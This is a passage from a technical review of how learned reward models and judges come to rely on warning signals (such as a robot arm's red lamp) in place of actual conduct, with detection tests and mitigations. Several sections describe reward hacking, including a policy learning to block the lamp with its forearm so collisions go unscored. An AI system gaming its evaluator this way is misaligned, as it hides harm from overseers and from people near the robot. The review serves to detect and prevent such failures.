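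Text edits have the same problem, because a language model asked to change one thing often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this by rewriting twice. They demonstrated the method with a feature that should not matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that did, and asked GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. It corrected the errors as well. These are the scores for one review:

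| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewritten again | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the whole set, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from one rewrite grew steadily less accurate.

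The method requires that adding the feature have the same side effects as removing it, and that those side effects change the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. It could also work for a lamp. The tester would retouch a clip of a lit lamp to make the lamp look dark, retouch the result to make it look lit again, and compare the two retouched clips, since both would carry traces of editing. The comparison would fail if lighting a lamp left more visible traces than darkening one.

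### How UNMASK separates correlation from use

Ravuru and Srivastava automated most of these steps for text classifiers. *UNMASK* first collects patterns that go with a label, as it did with RewardBench 2. Each pattern is a short yes-or-no program, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains "never". A second test on held-out data removes patterns that passed the first by chance. The researchers then check whether the classifier tends to give the associated label even when it is wrong.

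For each remaining pattern, GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the pattern but should leave the correct label unchanged. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the label. A pattern counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. A person audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

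The main experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers also used SST-2 and IMDB, two collections of film reviews where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

| Data | Classifier | Patterns tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | BERT | 10 | 9 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
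| SST-2 | BERT | 5 | 0 |
| IMDB | BERT | 8 | 0 |

BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, learned from the same MNLI data, but BERT used three patterns that RoBERTa did not. A correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model uses it, and this also applies to the refusal phrases in RewardBench 2.

A pattern that fails the test may still affect the model. The one MNLI pattern that neither classifier appeared to use had the highest odds ratio, about 10. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, close to the 7.9 points for negation words, a pattern the test did confirm. The researchers had only 27 usable pairs for it, compared with 421 for negation words, so the test may have been too weak to detect the effect.

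In the film-review test, the patterns were words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and removing them changed the probability by less than one point on average. The edits had to keep each review's overall opinion, so other words of praise or blame presumably remained. The result therefore seems to show only that the classifier did not depend on those particular words. It must still have detected the opinion from something else in the text.

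When several patterns occur together, *UNMASK* normally removes them all at once, which can exaggerate the effect of each. In a test on abusive online comments, all ten patterns passed when removed together, but only nine passed for BERT when removed separately. A robot's red lamp and its error message would often appear together too, so a tester should edit them separately as well as together.

### Checking the policy

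Edits show how the score changes, but they do not predict what a policy will learn. In Michaud and colleagues' grid game, a reward model with badly wrong outputs still trained a good policy. The tester therefore needs to train a policy on the evaluator's scores and count collisions and hidden lamps with a camera the evaluator does not use. If a reliable record of success exists, a second policy trained on that record provides a baseline.

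A clean result is weak evidence if the policy never covered the lamp. The tester can check this case directly by recording a collision in which the arm's forearm blocks the lamp. If that clip scores higher than careful work, a policy that explores more could learn to cover the lamp.

A separate test can show whether the policy itself follows a misleading cue. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, look for situations in which the policy is about to earn a large reward, change one feature, and let the policy continue. If it fails, it may have relied on a correlation that the change broke, or the change may have made the task impossible. To find out which, they also train policies that cannot use certain features. If one of those succeeds in the altered situation, the task was still possible and the original policy had relied on a misleading correlation.

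The researchers tried this on two small simulated tasks, using policies deliberately trained to rely on the wrong feature. In one, a taxi used a description of the passenger to guess the destination. The method detected the fault in four of the 16 situations it examined. These were the drop-off points, where the destination matters. In the other task, a car followed the vehicle ahead and ignored the traffic light. The method detected the fault when the vehicle ahead drove through a red light. After the researchers retrained both policies to use the right features, the method no longer detected the fault in either.

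The traffic task is closer to the warning lamp case, because the vehicle ahead is a useful sign only while it obeys the light. But both tasks describe the world with five or six numbers, and people did part of the analysis by hand. With camera images, training a policy for every combination of features would be impractical. For the arm, a tester could train just two policies, one with the lamp in view and one with it masked, and compare how they behave with the lamp stuck on or off.

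### Is it known how common this is?

How often this happens is unknown. No published survey appears to have sampled learned evaluators and counted how many rely on warnings or other indicators.

Fein and colleagues came closest to measuring how often this happens. They applied one test to five reward models, and all five failed. However, they chose the models mostly for their strong performance, three came from the same family, and the test concerned hedges rather than warnings. Neuhaus and colleagues carried out a census of ImageNet and found 322 misleading features in 233 of its 1,000 classes. Their census gives a rate for classes in one collection of photographs, not for evaluators, and none of the features was a warning.

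Published cases cannot establish how often evaluators have this fault, because researchers tend to test the evaluators they already suspect and are more likely to publish failures. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 evaluators rely on a warning. Researchers test 50 that look suspicious and find that 30 rely on it. They publish 27 of these 30 positive results and 3 of the 20 negative ones. The published rate would be 90 per cent (27 of 30), although the true rate is 10 per cent.

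Medical imaging has a real example of such selection. According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, many COVID-19 detection systems were trained on X-rays in which the positive and negative cases came from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. This made the systems unusually likely to learn shortcuts, and their failures are therefore not representative of classifiers in general.

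The published percentages also count different things. The nine out of ten in *UNMASK* is a share of patterns in one classifier, all of them chosen because they correlated with a label. *CUARewardBench* breaks down 53 mistakes by one judge. In several other experiments, including those by Adebayo and colleagues and by Gajcin and Dusparic, the researchers deliberately built the fault into the model.

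To estimate how often this happens, a study would have to randomly sample evaluators from a list, such as all the robot reward models and screen judges released publicly in a given year. It would need to sample trained reward models and prompted judges separately, because they probably differ in how they treat warnings. Companies keep many of their evaluators private, so the result would apply only to public ones unless companies agreed to run the same test.

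For each evaluator, researchers would record whether its usual observations contain indicators and, where the training data are available, how closely the indicators correlate with the labels. They would then run the four-cell test and report the effect of the warning, the effect of conduct, and whether the evaluator ranks bad conduct with the warning off above good conduct with the warning on. They would have to set the threshold for reliance in advance. If the true rate were about 20 per cent, they would need roughly 60 evaluators to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. If they found no cases among 30 evaluators, the true rate could still be nearly 10 per cent.

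Such a survey would not explain why some evaluators rely on warnings and others do not. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a design that could help explain this. The researchers added artificial marks to medical images, varied how strongly the marks correlated with the diagnosis in training, and tested on images where the marks were equally common in both classes. Doing the same with a warning lamp would show how reliable the lamp has to be before an evaluator starts to depend on it. A developer who knew how often the lamp was right in the training clips could then estimate the risk for that particular evaluator, which an overall rate would not show.

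## Which design practices prevent it, and what do they cost?

Developers can act against substitution and sign reversal at every stage of building an evaluator, from designing the screen that raters watch to using the finished score. Most remedies make the score depend less on the warning, so they also discard accurate information that the warning provides. In the earlier example, where the alarm was 95 per cent accurate and the image reading 75 per cent, hiding the alarm would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points while the alarm worked and raise it by 25 once the alarm failed.

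Nobody appears to have tested these remedies on an evaluator that relied on a real warning. The evidence comes from chatbots, games, simulated driving and computer-use agents, and several of the studies are about policies rather than evaluators.

### Showing the warning to raters only

A red lamp can alert a rater to a collision that the camera hardly shows. A developer can leave the lamp on the rating screen and remove it from the evaluator's copy of the clip, because the evaluator can learn from the rater's choice without seeing the lamp.

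Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested displays of this kind in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People compared short routes that a delivery vehicle took through a grid, where every move, coin and goal had a known value in points. One group saw each route's total points, another saw its regret (how far its moves fell short of the best available ones), and a control group saw only the routes. Each group had about 40 people, and the researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers. The program that learned the reward received only people's choices.

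Both displays significantly shifted people's choices towards the number on the screen. Rewards learned from those choices produced near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from the control group's choices, although the advantage of showing total points disappeared with the largest training sets.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard the displays as a proof of concept, because a program can show the true reward only if somebody has already specified it. A warning lamp avoids this problem because the robot already has one. But the experiment also suggests a drawback: a display changes the raters' labels. The Franka lamp turns red when the controller loses communication, and raters who trust it will mark down clips in which the arm did nothing wrong. If the arm always stops in the same pose when this happens, the evaluator may learn to penalise that pose, even if the lamp is hidden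 from it.

Instructions to raters might limit this. When the researchers changed only the question people answered, choices shifted significantly in some settings but not in others. A developer could ask raters to judge the arm and treat the lamp as a reason to watch the clip again.

### Covering the warning in the observation

Masking is the most common precaution in games. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score, and Brown and colleagues also hid the lives counter for their T-REX method. More recently, *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) removed the score from a car-racing game by cropping 12 of the picture's 96 rows. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) switched off interface elements and score indicators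 in six Atari games so that its networks would not rely on them.

Masking a warning lamp in the model's input prevents the model from depending on it, but only if the mask is complete. The mask should cover the lamp's position in every frame, because a black rectangle that appears only when the lamp is lit also reveals the warning. It should also cover reflections and any alarm text, and look the same in training and in use. If the camera moves, the mask has to follow the lamp.

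Delaying the lamp, as Breakout delays its score, is less reliable. A model that compares whole clips can still use a late lamp unless the delay is longer than the clip. But with a delay that long, the red light appears in a later clip, where the arm may be working properly.

Masks can also remove information that the model needs. *Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (2022) reports an extreme case, in which policies saw the game only through a window. When the window shrank from 130 to 100 pixels, the score in BeamRider fell from 1,498 to 427, because enemy ships shoot from about 100 pixels away. The closest evidence for reward models comes from Tien and colleagues, whose feeding robot nearly always failed when the reward model received no data about the food.

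How much useful information masking removes depends on the task. Covering a lives counter hides how many lives are left, which matters if a risky move is acceptable with three lives but not with one. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to ignore that number, so masking it would have removed nothing the labels were supposed to reflect. But they also covered the speedometer in Enduro, and speed is part of how well somebody drives.

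Masking most of an image does not necessarily lower a policy's score. Krauss and Yairi trained a network to find the parts of the image that best predicted a human player's next move. Policies that received only those parts, about 16 per cent of the encoded image, scored 1.10 times as much as policies that received the full image, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Breaking the link in the training data

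A developer can also leave the warning lamp visible and train the evaluator on clips in which the lamp's state is unrelated to the robot's behavior. In a simulator, this only requires switching the lamp on and off at random. With a real robot, editing the video is safer than disabling a warning that people nearby may need.

If the developer sets the lamp at random in half of the training clips, and the evaluator cannot tell which clips were edited, the lamp's agreement with the labels falls from 95 to 72.5 per cent. Its log-odds weight falls from 2.94 to 0.97, just below the image's weight of 1.10, which corresponds to 75 per cent accuracy. The lamp still affects the score, but the image decides the verdict whenever the two disagree. The image begins to outweigh the lamp once about 44 per cent of the clips have a random lamp. The drawback is that verdicts on ordinary clips are now right only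 75 per cent of the time, as they would be with the lamp covered.

Editing pairs gives more control. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried this on text reward models that favoured five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had language models rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the reward models' choices with people's. The exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

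To correct this, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, and asked GPT-4o to add it to the answer that people had rejected. They kept the original preference and trained the reward models further on the new pairs, along with some ordinary comparisons. The gap between how often the models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points on average. The share of pairs on which the models disagreed with most people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but the result varied by feature:

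| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models had favored lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less. The new pairs put the feature only in the worse answer, so they trained the models to penalize it, whether or not the models had overvalued it before.

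The direction of the edit matters just as much for a warning lamp. If the evaluator scores the lamp as good, the developer should light it in the worse clip of each pair. If the evaluator relies on the lamp instead of the conduct, the developer should light it in the better clip and turn it off in the worse one. The wrong edit would strengthen the fault, so the developer should run the four-cell test first.

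Pairs labelled as ties are safer because they teach the evaluator to ignore the lamp instead of reversing its preference. The simplest such pair is a clip and an edited copy in which only the lamp's light differs. The earlier model that saw only the lamp learned to score lamp-off clips 2.2 points higher, from comparisons that those clips won nine times in ten. Adding an equal number of ties would reduce this gap to 0.85 points, and adding three times as many would reduce it to 0.41. A model that could also see the arm's conduct should need fewer ties, because conduct would explain most of the original choices.

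*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* creates ties without editing the answers. It takes two answers to one question, pairs them with an unrelated question, and labels them a tie because neither is useful. To fit these labels, a model that has learned to reward bullet points has to stop rewarding them in irrelevant answers. The same method could pair two clips of cup-fetching with the instruction "close the drawer", which neither clip fulfills. The developer would need to use only clips without a real accident, because a clip with a collision would still be worse than one without.

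### Giving the exceptions more weight

If in some recordings the lamp doesn't match the conduct, the developer can give those recordings more weight in training. Of the 160 clips, the alarm matches the label in 152 and not in the other 8. Counting each of those 8 clips 19 times gives matches and mismatches equal weight, so the alarm no longer predicts the label. This method, called reweighting by group, requires the developer to know which sign is misleading, and it makes one mislabelled exception count as much as 19 ordinary clips.

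Active sampling looks for the exceptions automatically. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* on policies trained on recordings of a simple traffic game. A car drives in a queue towards a goal and has to stop at a red light. A tile in the corner flashes yellow whenever the car ahead stops, like a brake light. A policy that followed only the tile would choose the right action in 98 per cent of the data, but it would fail when the car is first in the queue at a red light.

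With uniform sampling, a policy trained with the tile needed four times as many gradient steps (small adjustments to the network's weights) as one trained without it. Gupta and colleagues sampled actively by training several networks on the same recordings and drawing more examples from the moments on which the networks disagreed. A policy trained this way learned about as quickly with the tile as the ordinary policy did without it. Favouring moments with a large prediction error instead gave much less consistent results between runs.

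Oversampling exceptions helps because the network trains on them more often. If 2 per cent of the recordings are exceptions and each has ten times the usual chance of selection, exceptions make up 17 per cent of the training samples. Uniform sampling also overcame the tile's effect eventually, so a developer who can train the network for long enough may not need anything else.

The benefit was larger in Enduro with the previous action printed on the screen. Active sampling earned about 40 per cent more reward than uniform sampling, and still beat it with only 70 per cent of the data. But Gupta and colleagues chose Enduro because it was one of only a few games, out of the 20 Atari games they tried, that showed the problem consistently.

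Active sampling requires several networks and regular rescoring of the whole dataset. Rescoring only the examples in the current batch took less computation per step, but training took twice as many steps. Rater mistakes are another risk for an evaluator, because a wrong label can look like a valuable exception. If the lamp matches every label, the recordings contain no exceptions to sample.

### Pointing the model towards the conduct

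People who watch a robot usually look at the part that matters, so a record of their eye movements can guide training. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded the gaze of people playing 15 Atari games and trained policies to copy their play. They added a term to the usual training loss:

total loss = error in predicted actions + λ × gap between network activity and gaze

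The second term compares a map of where the network is most active with a map of where the player looked, and λ sets the comparison's weight. The policy needs no gaze data after training.

In games with the previous action printed on the screen, this use of gaze as an extra training signal raised scores by an average of 27.1 per cent over plain imitation, compared with 12.8 per cent for the best other gaze method. The Seaquest score rose from 406 to 568, but scores in Road Runner and Up'n Down hardly changed. Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied the amount of gaze data in two games and got reasonable results with a fifth of it. In the driving simulator CARLA, scores rose by just over 8 per cent.

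These results may not carry over to a warning lamp. The method assumes that misleading signs do not affect where people look, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts can be distracted. The symbol in their games was added to the training images, so it probably did not attract the players' eyes, but warning lamps are designed to attract attention. If raters glance at the lamp in every bad clip, gaze training could increase the evaluator's reliance on it. Gaze also misses things that people monitor without looking directly at them. In Krauss and Yairi's experiments, policies given only the areas where a model predicted players would look did significantly worse than those given the parts relevant to the next move.

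Designers can also ask raters directly what matters. Kazantzidis and colleagues had raters compare clips of a simulated racing car and say first whether each clip was safe. If only one was safe, it won with a label of 1. If both were safe, the rater picked the better one, which won with a label of 0.75. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 fits best when the winner's reward is 1.1 points higher, whereas a label of 1 always fits better with a larger gap. Training therefore produces bigger reward differences for safety than for speed.

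After 500 comparisons, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It also drove more cautiously, and its return was significantly lower than that of the better plain-preference method. The safety questions added little work, raising the raters' time per comparison from 7.4 to 7.9 seconds and their total time from about 62 to 66 minutes.

The method needed accurate answers to the safety questions. It still worked when 60 per cent of the comparisons between two safe clips had wrong answers. But when the researchers corrupted answers about unsafe clips, safety declined, then collapsed once the error rate passed 15 per cent.

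Kazantzidis and colleagues used the reason only to set the strength of each preference, not to tell the model which part of the picture mattered. If a red lamp had been visible in the unsafe clips, their stronger labels could have given the lamp more weight. Their reward model did seem to use simple visual cues, as the car coped when the researchers changed the colour of only the road or only the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. This was probably because the model had learned that grey was safe and green was unsafe.

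Hwang and colleagues' method turns a stated reason, such as "avoids collisions", into a direction in the model's internal representation, and trains the model to score clips along that direction while giving less weight to everything else. It achieved up to 1.5 times the accuracy of the comparison methods when misleading features changed, and policies in new tasks performed up to twice as well. The same reason can apply to many tasks, so the work of collecting it is shared among them. A lamp that lights up when the arm hits something is a harder case than the coloured cubes in their experiments, because it may be closely associated with the phrase "avoids collisions".

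### Correcting the verdict

Retraining can make a judge stricter, as it did with OS-Shepherd, but a developer can also leave the judge alone and adjust its verdicts. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used a vision-language model that looked at the final screenshot and answered 1 for success or 0 for failure. They measured how often it passed failed runs (f) and rejected successful ones (m), then trained on

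corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose the judge passes a fraction f = 0.2 of failures and rejects a fraction m = 0.1 of successes. A pass is then worth 1.14 points and a rejection −0.29, so a real success earns 1 on average and a real failure earns 0. The formula works only if f and m add up to less than 1, so the judge must do better than guessing.

Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate agent for each operating system. These are its success rates on standard tasks:

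| System | Before training | Trained on raw verdicts | Trained on corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| Linux | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

The correction added 5.1 points on average, but only 1.6 with one agent for all three systems. The table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. The larger figure also calls for caution because, for any one system, the formula only shifts and stretches the reward, so a behaviour that earned more on average before the correction still earns more after it. The benefit probably comes from how the training algorithm handles the new scale, or partly from chance.

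For the same reason, the correction cannot fix substitution. In the invented clips from the first section, an evaluator that passes every clip without a lit lamp has f = 0.1 and m = 0.1, and the corrected reward averages 0 for bad conduct and 1 for good. Once the arm learns to hide the lamp, as in that example, the evaluator passes 82 per cent of bad clips. If the correction still uses the old error rates, bad conduct then earns an average of 0.9. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that error rates may change as the agent improves. Remeasuring them would restore the averages, but the evaluator would still be unable to recognise a hidden collision.

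The method also needs reliable labels. The researchers set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks and labelled the true outcomes to measure the judge's errors. With too few labels, the estimates of f and m are uncertain, and dividing by a small number magnifies the error.

### Keeping the penalty outside the learned score

If a sensor can measure the event directly, the developer can subtract a fixed penalty and leave the learned evaluator to judge everything else. A force sensor in the arm's wrist can register a blow to the table whether or not the lamp is in view:

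reward = learned score − penalty × (1 if the sensor registers a collision, otherwise 0)

The nearest test is *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), which added a reward learned from preferences to a fixed reward written in advance. In its camera-based robot tasks, one version of the fixed reward subtracted 1 point whenever the gripper left a permitted region. Policies trained on the combined reward outperformed those trained on preferences alone. However, the fixed reward mainly guided the robot towards the task, so the result is weak evidence about preventing accidents.

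Cao and colleagues' design also shows how a penalty can fail. They wanted the learned part to correct mistakes in the fixed part, and they report that the method worked even when the fixed part had the wrong sign. But the learned part should not be able to correct a safety penalty. It can range from −1 to 1 at each step, so with a penalty of 1, a forbidden position could score −1 + 1 = 0 while a permitted one scored −1. The penalty would have to exceed 2 to guarantee that forbidden positions scored lower than permitted ones at any given step.

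Even a penalty of that size may be too small over a whole run, because a collision might bring the penalty once and a higher learned score at many later steps. In the Seaquest experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, extra shooting time outweighed the penalty in a similar way. Ending the run after a collision can help, provided the policy does not gain by ending a bad run early. A penalty that is too large, though, can teach the arm to stand still.

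A sensor can also miss unwanted contact. The arm could learn to push objects just gently enough to stay below the threshold, and a wrist sensor will not detect a blow from the elbow. But the arm cannot change the sensor's reading by blocking the camera, which removes the easiest way to cheat.

### When should an evaluator see a warning?

The practices address different failures, and developers can combine them. Masking the lamp and penalising measured collisions work well together, because the collision sensor restores some of the information that the mask removes.

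| Practice | Failure addressed | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the warning to raters only | Evaluator reads the warning directly | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues: displays shifted choices and usually improved learned rewards | False alarms can enter the labels |
| Mask or crop the warning | Substitution and sign reversal | Michaud and colleagues: a Seaquest reward model relied on the visible score | Loses events that only the warning reveals |
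| Vary the warning at random | Substitution and sign reversal | Calculation only | Less accurate while the warning works |
| Train on edited pairs | Substitution or sign reversal, depending on the edit | Bharadwaj and colleagues: disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5% | Editing work, overcorrection |
| Reweight or sample exceptions | Substitution | Gupta and colleagues: removed most of a fourfold delay, in policies | Extra computing, needs exceptions |
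| Use gaze data | Attention to irrelevant signs | Banayeeanzade and colleagues: scores rose by 27.1%, in policies | Eye tracking, and lamps attract the eye |
| Ask raters for reasons | Preferences that do not show what mattered | Hwang and colleagues: up to 1.5 times the accuracy after a change | More rating time, sensitive to wrong reasons |
| Correct for judge error | Known, stable error rates | Sumyk and Kosovan: 5.1 points over raw verdicts | Labelled tasks, no protection against hidden warnings |
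| Add a separate penalty | Measurable events that the evaluator misses | Cao and colleagues: a fixed term helped in robot tasks | Needs a sensor and a suitable size |

A reasonable rule is to include a warning in an evaluator's input only if the warning adds information missing from the rest of the observation and the policy can change the warning only by changing its own conduct. The evaluator should also pass the four-cell test on clips where the conduct is clearly visible, by scoring good conduct with the warning on higher than bad conduct with the warning off.

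Some unreliable warnings are acceptable when a judge only gives verdicts. In the example with a 95 per cent alarm and a 75 per cent image reading, using the alarm gives more accurate verdicts as long as it has stopped tracking conduct in fewer than 44 per cent of clips. A reward model needs a stricter standard, because a policy that learns to hide the lamp can push that share towards 100 per cent during training. The Franka arm can cover its own lights, so a developer who trains it on an evaluator's scores should mask the lights and measure collisions separately.
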